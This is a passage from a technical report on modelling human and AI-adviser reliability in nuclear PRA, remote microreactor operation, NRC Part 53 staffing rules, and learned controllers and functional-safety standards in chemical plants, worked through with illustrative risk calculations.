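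4. **Minute 9.** The adviser blames a faulty sensor and recommends waiting. The operator accepts advice with probability 0.8, and the draw comes out as "accept".
5. **Minute 16.** Another level reading confirms the problem. The analyst's rule for trust cuts the acceptance probability to 0.3, and the stress multiplier goes up. The operator tries to open the valves by hand.
6. **Minute 23.** EMRALD has drawn a stuck valve, so the attempt fails and the operator turns to feed and bleed.
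7. **Minute 31.** Feed and bleed starts one minute too late, and the run counts as core damage.

The bad advice delayed the operator by seven minutes, and the stuck valve added another seven. With only one of these delays, the operator would have finished in time. An event tree could include both failures, but it wouldn't add their delays together.

The analyst then repeats the run with new random draws. If 800 of 10,000 runs end in core damage, the estimated probability is 8 percent. Rare outcomes take more runs, because the analyst needs roughly 100 failures to get the estimate within about 10 percent. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand therefore takes about 100,000 runs. If the plant model takes a minute per run, that is 69 days on one computer.

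The weakest part of this run is step 5. HUNTER's factors originally came from SPAR-H, which has no factor for trust in a machine, so the analyst would have to make up the rule.

### How ADS-IDAC differs

ADS-IDAC, an older approach that began at the University of Maryland, joins the Accident Dynamics Simulator to a model of Information, Decision and Action in a Crew context. *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification in the ADS-IDAC Dynamic PSA Software* (Diaconeasa and Mosleh, 2018) describes the two halves as a model of heat and water flow in the plant and a model of how the crew thinks.

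ADS-IDAC splits the run at each branching point and follows every branch, however unlikely, instead of drawing one random path at a time. Suppose the crew works slowly with probability 0.3 and, independently, wrongly believes the sensor is faulty with probability 0.2. Four runs cover all the combinations. If the core is damaged only when both happen, the probability of damage is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, with no sampling error.

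The drawback is the number of branches. Twenty two-way splits give more than a million paths, so the analyst has to drop some of them. Splitting crews into "slow" and "fast" also leaves out the very slow crew that random sampling would occasionally produce.

The crew model is the more important difference for AI advice. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* lists branches for equipment failures and for crew members skipping steps, relying on memory and activating a mental belief about the plant. The aim is partly to predict errors of commission, in which someone does something harmful because of what they think they know. Switching off a healthy pump because an adviser said to is one such error. A model that follows the written procedure includes it only if the analyst adds it. ADS-IDAC could treat the advice as another trigger for a belief, but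 the analyst would still need a probability for that branch.

A report on the NRC's website describes a version of the simulation that links the crew model to MELCOR, a computer code for severe accidents, and covers what operators do before and after core damage.

### Predicting operator error in real time

HUNTER and ADS-IDAC are for analysts working before an accident. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose running an operator model during one. They work mainly at Tsinghua University and released the paper in April 2026. Their system predicts how likely the operator is to make an error and uses the prediction to limit what an AI agent may do. It has four main parts:

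- A program that matches each written procedure step to the screens and buttons the operator will need.
- A simulated operator, built on a general model of human thinking called ACT-R, that predicts how long the steps will take. A language model writes its code.
- Another language model that estimates the chance of a thinking error, using the NRC's IDHEAS method.
- A "safety gate" that combines the two estimates and compares the result with a limit. If the risk is low, the AI agent may help the operator find the right screen. If it is high, the agent may only suggest an action, and the operator has to approve it.

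Xiao and colleagues consider the automatic coding a big advantage over HUNTER, which they say takes expertise in cognitive modelling and a lot of hand-written code. Ulrich and colleagues wanted to make HUNTER easier to use by building on existing procedures, so both groups see the effort it takes as a problem.

When the model predicts that the operator is overloaded, the gate tightens and relies on that same operator to judge the AI's suggestion. This stops the AI from acting alone, but an overloaded operator is probably the least likely to notice a bad suggestion.

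The test used a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor and shutdown test procedures. Xiao and colleagues first mention three graduate students, who spent 20 to 40 minutes each, but later refer to six participants. Six fits better with the three hours of data they report. The students marked each step on a card before and after doing it, which apparently eliminated skipped steps. This made the data on wrong clicks and delays cleaner, but skipped actions make up most of the human errors in a PRA.

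Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched the recorded mouse movements, but they don't give the size of the error. They also report that the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires. In the abstract they claim that the system limited unsafe recommendations in the experiment. However, they report no trial in which the gate stopped an unsafe AI recommendation, so they don't yet have evidence for this claim. They leave tests with working crews for future research.

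The system may also be too slow for some accidents. The language model takes up to 150 seconds to estimate the chance of error in a complex situation, which is an eighth of a 20-minute window.

### A network for situation awareness

In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) model situation awareness, which is how well operators understand what the plant is doing and will do next.

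They use a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats at each time step and carries some values over. Suppose an operator who understands the plant has a 0.95 probability of still understanding it one step later, and one who has lost track has a 0.2 probability of recovering. If the probability of understanding is 0.9 now, it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875 at the next step. In their network, factors such as training stay fixed during the accident, while stress and attention change. The data on stress come from skin sensors and the data on attention from pupil size.

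To build the network, five experts rated 11 PSFs in 212 event reports from Chinese plants, dated 2007 to 2021. Chen and colleagues chose reports that mentioned errors of perception or understanding, so the reports can help identify what was wrong when awareness failed. They can't show how often it fails, because nobody counted the times it didn't fail. The network's probabilities come largely from expert comparisons.

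At least one result seems to contradict their interpretation. They found a correlation of −0.25 between the scores for available time and stress, and took it to mean that time pressure increases stress. But high scores are good on their scale, so a 5 means plenty of time or very little stress. The negative correlation therefore means that people with more time tended to be more stressed.

They then tested the model with 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, in a simulated steam generator tube rupture. The model's probability of adequate awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762 during the accident. The table compares that probability with the operators' scores on questions about the state of the plant.

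| Phase | Model | Operators' score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.776 | 0.791 |
| Fault recognition | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| Start of recovery | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| Stabilisation | 0.762 | 0.778 |

The model is within about 2 percent each time, but the scores changed so little that a constant guess of 0.77 would have been slightly closer on average. A better test would include an accident in which some crews clearly lose track of the plant.

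Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict operators' ratings of their own awareness, with an average error of about 14 percent. A version that followed the accident over time was off by about 45 percent when predicting the changing factors, which are the main reason to use a dynamic model.

They used the same tube rupture to calibrate the network and to check it, and they warn that the network may not suit unfamiliar scenarios. They compared the network with awareness scores, not errors, so an analyst can't turn 0.77 into an HEP of 0.23. A crew can lose track for a while and still succeed by following the procedure. The network also has no factor for trust, and the level of automation stays fixed, so it can't represent a crew that stops trusting its adviser halfway through.

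### Are the missing numbers a reason to wait?

All these models need numbers that nobody has measured. Experiments have supplied rough values for only two of the six quantities in the advice formula. The seven-step run also needs a time for each procedure step, a rule for stress and a rule for trust.

The assumed spread of response times also has a large effect. Xiao and colleagues use a log standard deviation of 0.28, which they take from NRC guidance for actions inside the control room. Replacing 0.6 with 0.28 in the first calculation cuts the chance of being too late from 12 percent to 0.7 percent. With the slow takeover, the chance falls from 32 to 15 percent. Running the simulation 100,000 times would give a more precise answer for whichever value the analyst had picked, but it wouldn't help the analyst choose between 0.28 and 0.6.

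Response times are at least easier to measure than error probabilities, because crews that succeed provide them too. Suppose 20 crews have a median response time of 10 minutes, and the true log standard deviation is 0.6. The 95 percent range for the true median is about 7.7 to 13 minutes, which puts the chance of being too late between 6 and 24 percent. If the researchers counted only failures and saw 2 of the 20 crews fail, the range for that chance would be 1 to 32 percent. The narrower range depends on response times being lognormal, and very slow crews are the most likely to break that assumption.

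Idaho National Laboratory is working on this. *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives* studies how long HUNTER's basic units of work take, and *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* describes collecting simulator data to calibrate the model. Plant researchers have not yet run the experiments needed to get similar data on how trust changes after bad advice.

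Still, leaving a parameter out of the model implicitly assigns it a value. In the 40-minute example, the estimate rose from 3 to 8 percent without any new parameters, because the two jobs shared the available time. The further rise to 12 percent required a parameter for how much a crew that is slow at the first job also tends to be slow at the second. An analyst who treats the two jobs as independent sets that parameter to zero.

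To see whether changes in trust matter, the analyst can run the simulation once with a fixed probability that operators accept advice and once with a probability that drops after bad advice. If the core damage frequency barely changes, researchers don't need to measure the drop for this accident. If the frequency changes a lot, they should measure the drop next in the simulator.

For now, dynamic simulation seems better suited to the few accidents in which advice or a takeover affects the timing than to replacing the whole PRA. The analyst can simulate those accidents and put the important delays back into the event tree. In the advice example, the tree would have one branch for advice before minute 10 and another for advice after it.

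## Autonomous reactor control with few or no operators on site

Some microreactor developers want to run the reactors with nobody on site. A microreactor is small enough to transport and may produce only a few megawatts of electricity, so it can't spread the cost of a control-room crew over much output.

Suppose a 5-megawatt reactor needs two operators on shift at all times. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) Covering nights, weekends and holidays takes about ten employees. If each costs $150,000 a year and the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, the operators add about $38 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. If the same ten people supervised ten reactors from one office, they would add less than $4.

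The NRC and INL held a workshop in early 2024 to find out what developers were planning. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, report that the plans ranged from no remote operation to remote monitoring of a nearly autonomous plant. They define remote operation as controlling the reactor from outside the site boundary. In remote monitoring, people offsite watch the data but send no commands. Either can be combined with more or less autonomy.

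### What passive safety removes from the PRA

Many of these plans depend on passive safety, which uses physical effects such as rising warm air instead of pumps and commands. If a small reactor can lose its decay heat to the surrounding air, its PRA does not need to include feed and bleed, the crew's last resort in the feedwater example.

Someone still has to keep the air path open. Suppose the path fails by itself with probability 0.00001. Once a year, technicians cover the air duct for an inspection, and one time in a thousand they forget to remove the cover. Staff on site would notice the next day, but at an unattended site the cover stays on until the next monthly visit.

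| Cause of failure | Staff on site | Monthly visits |
|---|---|---|
| Air path fails by itself | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Cover left on | 0.001 × 1/365 = 0.000003 | 0.001 × 1/12 = 0.000083 |
| Total | 0.000013 | 0.000093 |

The technicians are equally careful in both cases, but the cooling is about seven times more likely to be unavailable at the unattended site. A sensor on the duct could remove most of this difference, and the analyst would then need the sensor's failure probability.

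Sweden's nuclear regulator commissioned a study of this shift for small modular reactors (SMRs), which share many features with microreactors. For *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, and they concluded that HRA for SMRs will have to pay more attention to latent errors, such as the forgotten cover. Operators who no longer control the plant directly may make fewer mistakes during an accident, but they also have fewer chances to make up for someone else's earlier mistake. Maintenance and field work could affect safety more than they do today.

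### How NAMAC chooses an action

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) is an example of what software might do in place of an on-site crew. North Carolina State University developed it with partners including INL and the engineering company Zachry. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of NAMAC on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho.

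In the test, one of the two main coolant pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds. Less sodium flows through the core and the fuel heats up. NAMAC has to keep the hottest point in the fuel below 685°C, a limit the researchers chose for the test. It works in five steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** No sensor measures the hottest fuel, so a neural network estimates its temperature from the sodium temperature at three places.
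2. **Options.** The program lists possible speeds for the healthy pump and possible fuel temperatures at which to start speeding it up.
3. **Prediction.** Another neural network predicts the highest fuel temperature that each option would produce.
4. **Choice.** The program subtracts each prediction from the limit and picks the option with the largest margin. If no option stays below the limit, it recommends shutting the reactor down.
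5. **Discrepancy check.** After the action, the program compares the predicted temperature with the diagnosis network's latest estimate. If they differ too much, it alerts the operator and recommends a shutdown.

Ten seconds after the pump began to slow, NAMAC recommended running the other pump at 150 percent of its normal speed.

| Case | Highest fuel temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 698.8°C | −13.8°C |
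| Recommended action, as NAMAC predicted | 664.1°C | 20.9°C |
| Recommended action, in the simulated plant | 655.5°C | 29.5°C |

The recommendation worked, and the prediction erred on the cautious side. The diagnosis error in this run was at most 13°C. But Lin and colleagues would accept a typical error of up to about 30°C from their networks, more than the predicted margin, so a network could pass their accuracy test and still recommend an action that overheats the fuel.

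The test also left out some delays. The researchers paused the simulated plant while NAMAC was calculating and assumed that the sensors were accurate and that information about the fault reached NAMAC immediately. With no action, the fuel reached its peak temperature less than 45 seconds after the recommendation. A remote operator would have had even less time to read the recommendation and act on it.

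North Carolina State University's *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System* describes NAMAC as a source of recommendations to operators, which makes it less autonomous than its name suggests. Lin and colleagues suggest that it might replace traditional control guidelines at remote microreactors. If NAMAC acted without waiting for approval, it would move on Bye's map from the operator loop to a path that bypasses the control room, and the PRA would have to model its wrong choices as plant actions instead of bad advice.

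A later version of the system, described in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021), included more realistic pumps, partial to complete losses of flow, and several operating goals to balance. It still covered only one kind of failure, so it did not have to identify which accident was happening. The 2020 version had made serious errors when a pump slowed faster than in its training data.

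### Whether the discrepancy checker is independent

The checker is supposed to catch those errors, but it relies on the diagnosis network, which also supplies the starting temperature for the prediction. Suppose the fuel is at 690°C, which is over the limit, but the diagnosis network reads 25°C too low and reports 665°C. If NAMAC had predicted 664°C, the checker finds a difference of only one degree and does nothing.

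An analyst should therefore model a diagnosis error as one event that can make both the recommendation and the check fail. Suppose NAMAC makes a bad recommendation in 1 percent of accidents and the checker misses 5 percent of those recommendations. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.0005. Adding a diagnosis error that causes both with probability 0.002 raises the total to 0.0025, five times as high. The PRA should also include the checker's false alarms, because each one could cause an unnecessary shutdown.

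A more independent check would use a different kind of model. *GURU* (2026) describes a planned simulation model for operating a transportable microreactor under human supervision. Learned models would rank the options quickly, and validated physics calculations would determine the decision. Those calculations wouldn't repeat a network's training errors, but they could still use the same faulty sensor readings.

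PRA methods can also help with the prediction step. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 tool from Ohio State University researchers, who trained a network to imitate a dynamic event tree linked to plant simulations. An operator could then get a forecast during an accident without waiting for the full simulation.

### Human errors at a remote control centre

Moving the crew away from the reactor adds new ways to fail. Hughes Green and colleagues describe three hypothetical arrangements. For each one, the right-hand column gives an example of a failure that an analyst might add.

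| Arrangement | Who controls the reactor | Failure to add |
|---|---|---|
| Control room on site, monitoring centre elsewhere | Local crew | The crew follows wrong advice from the monitoring centre |
| Remote control centre, full control room on site | Remote crew, with a local crew able to take over | Each crew thinks the other has control |
| Remote control centre, limited controls on site | Remote crew | The link fails and nobody reaches the site in time |

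**Lost communication.** Suppose a remote crew fails to shut the reactor down with probability 0.02 when the data link works and always fails when it is down. If the link is down 0.1 percent of the time, the overall failure probability is about 0.021, so link outages add little. But if an earthquake has a 30 percent chance of cutting the link, the failure probability after an earthquake is about 0.31. The analyst therefore needs a separate link failure probability for each initiating event. A backup cable does little to reduce that probability for an earthquake if both cables cross the same bridge, because damage to the bridge could cut both.

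When control passes between the remote centre and the site, both crews have to agree on the state of the plant and on who is in charge. Hughes Green and colleagues warn that small differences between the two sets of screens, such as in their use of colours, could mislead the new crew about the plant's state. The human error probability (HEP) for taking over should therefore include misunderstanding the plant's state as well as responding too slowly.

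Hughes Green and colleagues cite research on remote air traffic control and shipping in which people had serious difficulty managing several locations at once. They also warn that an operator could confuse one reactor with another. If a crew shuts down reactor 4 instead of reactor 7, the faulty reactor keeps running and a healthy one is disturbed. A PRA that covers each reactor separately could easily miss that a single error affects both.

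The number of reactors matters most when something affects them all. Suppose each of ten reactors needs the crew's full attention once a year, for two hours. If the events are independent, a second reactor will need attention while the crew is handling the first about once in 50 years. But if a regional power failure disturbs all ten reactors once every ten years, that alone overloads the crew five times as often.

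If a power failure affects ten reactors, and the crew needs five minutes for each one, it can reach only six within 30 minutes. If every reactor needs attention within that time, the crew will be late for the other four even if it makes no mistakes. A single human error probability (HEP) for "crew fails to respond" doesn't capture this, because the probability depends on the reactor's place in the queue.

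### Using existing HRA methods

Few microreactor studies have analysed human error quantitatively so far. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, searched for microreactor studies from 2020 to 2025 and found eight that did. Some took overall accident rates from transport databases, which include human error but don't separate it from other causes. Only one used a formal HRA method, a simplified SPAR-H that applied the base error probabilities without performance-shaping factors.

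Radziszewski and Sakurahara, who work at the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to know how much uncertainty the shortage of data creates. They used a small model that resembles the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA. It combines two basic error probabilities, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and adjusts them with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, for conditions that make errors more likely:

HEP = [1 − (1 − *θ*₁)(1 − *θ*₂)] × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1)]

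With basic probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the first bracket is 0.049. Weights of 2 and 3 make the second bracket 4, so the HEP is about 0.2. SPAR-H would multiply the weights, giving a factor of 6 instead of 4.

They then made up 21 rows of data structured roughly like the NRC's database, which has fewer entries for harsher conditions, and used Bayes' rule to estimate each parameter. In their three cases, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. They consider this spread comparable to the uncertainty in other PRA inputs. Where a condition had fewer than three data entries, the ratio could reach 5 to 10.

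These ratios depend partly on an assumption that every weight lies between 1 and 5. If there were no data on a condition, its weight could be anywhere in that range, and the 95th percentile would be only four times the 5th. If supervising ten reactors made an error 20 times more likely, the model could not represent that increase. Radziszewski and Sakurahara call their results preliminary and are repeating the analysis with the full method and the real data.

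The real data also come mainly from conventional control rooms, so more data from those rooms would narrow the range without showing whether it applies to a remote crew. Blackett and colleagues expect early HRAs for SMRs to be highly uncertain, and they found little public information about how developers intend to operate the plants. They accept that safer reactor designs can offset some of this uncertainty, but they still want a thorough analysis of the human contribution to risk. Their project's second report, planned for autumn 2026, is meant to list generic operator tasks, which would at least give analysts a common starting point.

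### Staffing rules

The older US staffing rule, from 1983, is based on large reactors. It requires a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on shift. The NRC has acknowledged that these numbers could be too high or too low for a new design, and developers can apply for an exemption if they can justify a different crew.

NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, won approval for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The older rule required four operators for one reactor. But the control room is at the plant, so the approval is a weak precedent for remote operation.

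The NRC published new licensing rules, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) gives 29 April as the effective date and describes the rules as optional. Under Part 53, applicants propose their own crew sizes and the NRC reviews them.

Part 53 also creates a class of plant called a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", which can use operators with a simpler form of licence. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the online federal code, lists five criteria. In brief, the plant has to:

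- meet its safety limits without relying on human action
- show through a PRA or other risk evaluation that it can handle the analysed accidents without human action
- assign no essential safety function to a person
- use safety features that credible human errors can't disable and that don't need manual operation when equipment fails
- need no important human action as an extra layer of defence.

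An adviser like NAMAC can't help a plant meet these criteria if a person has to carry out its recommendations. The forgotten duct cover could also disqualify a plant, unless its designers made the error harmless or impossible, for example with a cover that technicians can't fit while the reactor is running. The criteria therefore remove operator actions from the analysis but require a careful search for maintenance errors. They include no probability threshold below which an error stops being "credible".

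eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires even these plants to have enough licensed operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually. The operators must be able to shut a reactor down immediately "from their location", wording that doesn't require them to be on site. Their duties include controlling maintenance and sending staff to the plant, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*.

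eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* lets a plant adjust its output automatically to match demand, provided that a protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately reject an unsafe request. If a learned controller is responsible for rejecting unsafe requests, the analyst should include its failure to do so as a possible initiating event.

### Bye and the developers

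Bye expects that operating a plant safely around the clock will always need people. He spoke in the *Me, Myself, and AI* session at the NRC's 2026 conference, and the programme gives his subtitle as "How Human-in-the-Loop Enables Faster Deployment". A practical argument for keeping a person in charge is that the developer then has less to prove about the software.

Joe Halackna, chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor, spoke in the same session on "Reimagining the Nuclear Industry with AI". eVinci uses heat pipes instead of coolant pumps to carry heat from the core, so the pump failure in the NAMAC test could not happen there. This supports part of the developers' case, since they can reasonably argue that a reactor with fewer parts to manage needs fewer people.

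A PRA may even show that an operator makes such a plant less safe. Suppose passive cooling fails in one accident in 100,000, and an operator could recover from 90 percent of those failures. The operator then prevents nine failures per million accidents. If the operator also wrongly disables the cooling in more than nine accidents per million, the plant would be safer without the operator. Nine per million is below the minimum HEP that Whaley and colleagues suggest, so an analyst who applies that minimum could not show a benefit from having the operator unless the design made the error impossible.

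But this calculation covers only accidents that the analyst has thought of. People may be most useful in unforeseen accidents, and a PRA gives them no credit for that. Part 53 partly addresses this by requiring every plant to have engineering expertise available to its operators for situations that their procedures and training don't cover. It isn't yet possible to determine from operating experience how many people a plant needs. The Swedish regulator notes in its introduction to the study by Blackett and colleagues that there are no reliable data to support the claim that SMRs need fewer operators.

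## Learned controllers and safety functions in chemical plants and offshore

A learned controller has operated valves at a chemical plant in Japan since 2022, while microreactor developers are still making the case for software control. Process plants also use a shorter risk calculation than a full PRA, and it shows how much the risk depends on the equipment around the controller.

### Layers of protection

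In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst follows one cause to one consequence. The cause creates a demand, an occasion on which the plant's protections have to act. The analyst multiplies the frequency of demands by the probability that each protection fails:

accident frequency = demand frequency × P(first layer fails) × P(second layer fails) × …

This is the same arithmetic as one path through an event tree, usually with each number rounded to a power of ten.

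Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes the layers as an onion around the process. The innermost layer is the control system and the operators who keep the plant running normally. The next layers are alarms, relief valves and the shutdown system, which stop a loss of control from becoming a leak or an explosion. The outer layers, such as water sprays and the fire brigade, limit the harm after a release.

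Suppose a learned controller sets the liquid level in a distillation column. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) It overfills the column once every ten years. An alarm then tells the operators, who fail to respond in time on one occasion in ten, and a separate shutdown system fails on one occasion in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year

Now suppose the alarm reads the same level sensor as the controller. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller keeps adding liquid and the alarm stays silent. The alarm earns no credit, so its failure probability is 1:

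0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year

The shared sensor makes the estimate ten times higher. That is too pessimistic if some of the overfills have other causes, because the alarm still works when the controller misjudges a correct reading. An analyst with evidence about the causes can treat them separately. If the sensor is to blame for a fifth of the overfills, the results are:

- Sensor fault: 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0002
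- Controller error: 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00008

The total is 0.00028 per year. Without evidence for the one-fifth, the analyst should probably use 0.001. Giving the alarm its own sensor would restore most of its credit. If the shutdown system also relied on the faulty sensor, none of the protections would work, and sensor faults alone would cause an accident every 50 years.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

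The Japanese controller runs a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, which belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began. The column has to hold a steady liquid level while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather disturb it. Yokogawa supplied the controller. According to its case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant had tried and failed to automate two of the valves with conventional methods, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

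The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. It learned on a simulator rather than on the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked it against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specifications. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation.

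The plant kept its conventional protections:

- Fixed rules limit what the AI can do.
- The existing alarms and interlocks stay active.
- Emergency shutdown and fire protection systems work alongside the control system.
- Operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary control.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a 2026 Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports his talk. Neither company has said which sensors the AI shares with the alarms, so an analyst would need the plant's drawings to choose between the two results in the overfill example.

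Yokogawa reports a 40 percent reduction in steam use compared with manual control. Manual control is also the right comparison for safety. An adjustment every 15 minutes is about 35,000 a year, and if operators got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 35 mistakes a year. Most would be harmless, but a controller could make some mistakes and still cause fewer demands on the safety functions than operators would.

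The operators' power to stop the AI is harder to credit as a safeguard. During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. In a real emergency, that call would take time. The AI was also working properly each time, so stopping it might have made the column less stable. The plant's staff say that operators are now comfortable with the AI, so they presumably interrupt it unnecessarily less often, but they may also be less suspicious when it is wrong.

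### What four years without trouble can prove

Sakura said that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. The 3/*n* rule for tests also applies to operating time. If a controller has run for *t* years without causing a demand, the 95 percent upper bound on its demand frequency is about 3/*t* per year.

| Record without a demand | 95% upper bound on demand frequency |
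|---|---|
| 35 days | About 31 per year |
| 4 years | 0.75 per year |
| 30 years | 0.1 per year |

Even if "without problems" means that the AI never caused a demand, four years is too short to support the example's rate of 0.1 demands per year. Using a rate of 0.75 instead gives an accident frequency of 0.00075 per year with an independent alarm. Ten similar columns could accumulate 30 years of experience in three years if they used the same software under similar conditions.

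The operating record also has to come from a single version of the controller. In 2023 Yokogawa said the same model had remained in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but according to its case study, a new version with better stability started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. If the case study is right, the 35-day trial tested an earlier version and shouldn't count towards the later version's record. Plant staff are also developing another model to hold the level within about 2 percent of its target instead of 5 percent, and they can go back to the current one if it doesn't work.

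### How much an ordinary control system can claim

IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for shutdown systems in the process industry. Under clause 9.3 of edition 2.1, a plant can count its ordinary control system as a protection layer, but only for a risk reduction factor of ten or less. The analyst therefore can't give the control system a failure probability below 0.1, however well it performs.

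Marszal, who sits on a committee that works on the standard, explains the clause with a fired heater, in which a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can protect the tubes by turning the flame down to a minimum, which avoids the long restart that follows a full shutdown. The plant can claim the factor of ten for this response if it documents and tests the response, and if the response is independent of whatever stopped the flow and of the other protection layers.

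It often isn't independent. Suppose the failed flow controller, the high-temperature alarm and the minimum-flame function all run on the same control system. An analyst who treats them as separate would calculate:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

But IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system to be counted only twice in one scenario. Its failure as the cause counts once, so the analysis can credit either the alarm or the minimum-flame function, but not both. This raises the estimate to 0.0001 per year, or to 0.001 per year if the remaining layer shares the failed sensor.

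Marszal also warns that a backup controller on hot standby doesn't count as redundancy. The same would apply to a second copy of a learned controller.

HSE, the British safety regulator, also limits how reliable an analyst can assume the controller itself to be. The limit is one failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. A company that needs a lower failure rate to show that the risk is tolerable is relying on the controller for safety and has to treat it as a safety-related system. Kenexis notes that clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 also limits the reliability that can be claimed.

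The 0.1 per year in the overfill example is therefore close to the lowest rate an analyst can claim for an ordinary controller. A learned controller can still lower the risk estimate if it replaces something worse. If manual control overfilled the column every two years, changing to a controller that did so every ten years would cut the risk by four-fifths. A vendor who claimed one overfill in 100 years would need to develop the controller as a safety system.

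### AI inside the safety system

The rules for that come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics and software. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails on between one in 100 and one in ten demands, and each higher level, up to SIL 4, fails a tenth as often.

The 2010 edition rates AI "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test, and harder to show free of design faults. A developer can still use AI at these levels with a good enough justification. At SIL 1 the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* points out.

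In the overfill example, the shutdown system fails once in a hundred demands, which is just within SIL 1. If the alarm loses its credit, the plant can return to 0.0001 accidents per year by improving the shutdown system to one failure in a thousand demands, which makes it a SIL 2 function. A shared sensor on the alarm could therefore move the shutdown system into the range where the standard advises against AI.

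The advice may not have been written for modern learning systems. *AI at work* (2021) finds that the 2010 edition mentions AI as an efficient way to predict and correct faults but doesn't cover systems that learn.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 as still in development, with the final vote closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 edition remains in force until then. According to IEC, Part 2 of the new edition adds requirements on common cause failures.

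The new edition replaces the general warning about AI with classes of software technology taken from an earlier report. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only together with requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, offers guidance rather than requirements on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI by how well engineers can check it and how close it is to a safety function. India adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

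Existing safety standards are enough to check class I technology. Class II needs extra methods, such as more testing. For class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

The second scale describes how the plant uses the AI. The examples on the right are hypothetical.

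| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and able to make its decisions | A network that decides when to close a shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without making its decisions | A diagnostic tool that flags a failing pressure sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | A tool that drafts shutdown logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller that changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
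| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A production planner with no route to the controls |

The Yokkaichi controller seems to belong at level C, since a mistake could put a demand on the shutdown system. At that level, the report accepts class I or class II technology with suitable requirements but offers no method for class III. It accepts any class at level D, because the plant's design prevents the AI's errors from affecting the safety function.

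The report also allows learning after installation only at level D. This looks stricter than the position of Winther and Fredriksen, who would let a controller keep learning if a monitor could return control to a conventional one. The two positions are compatible only if the monitor separates the AI from the safety function well enough to justify level D, but a controller that can still trigger the shutdown system is hard to place at that level.

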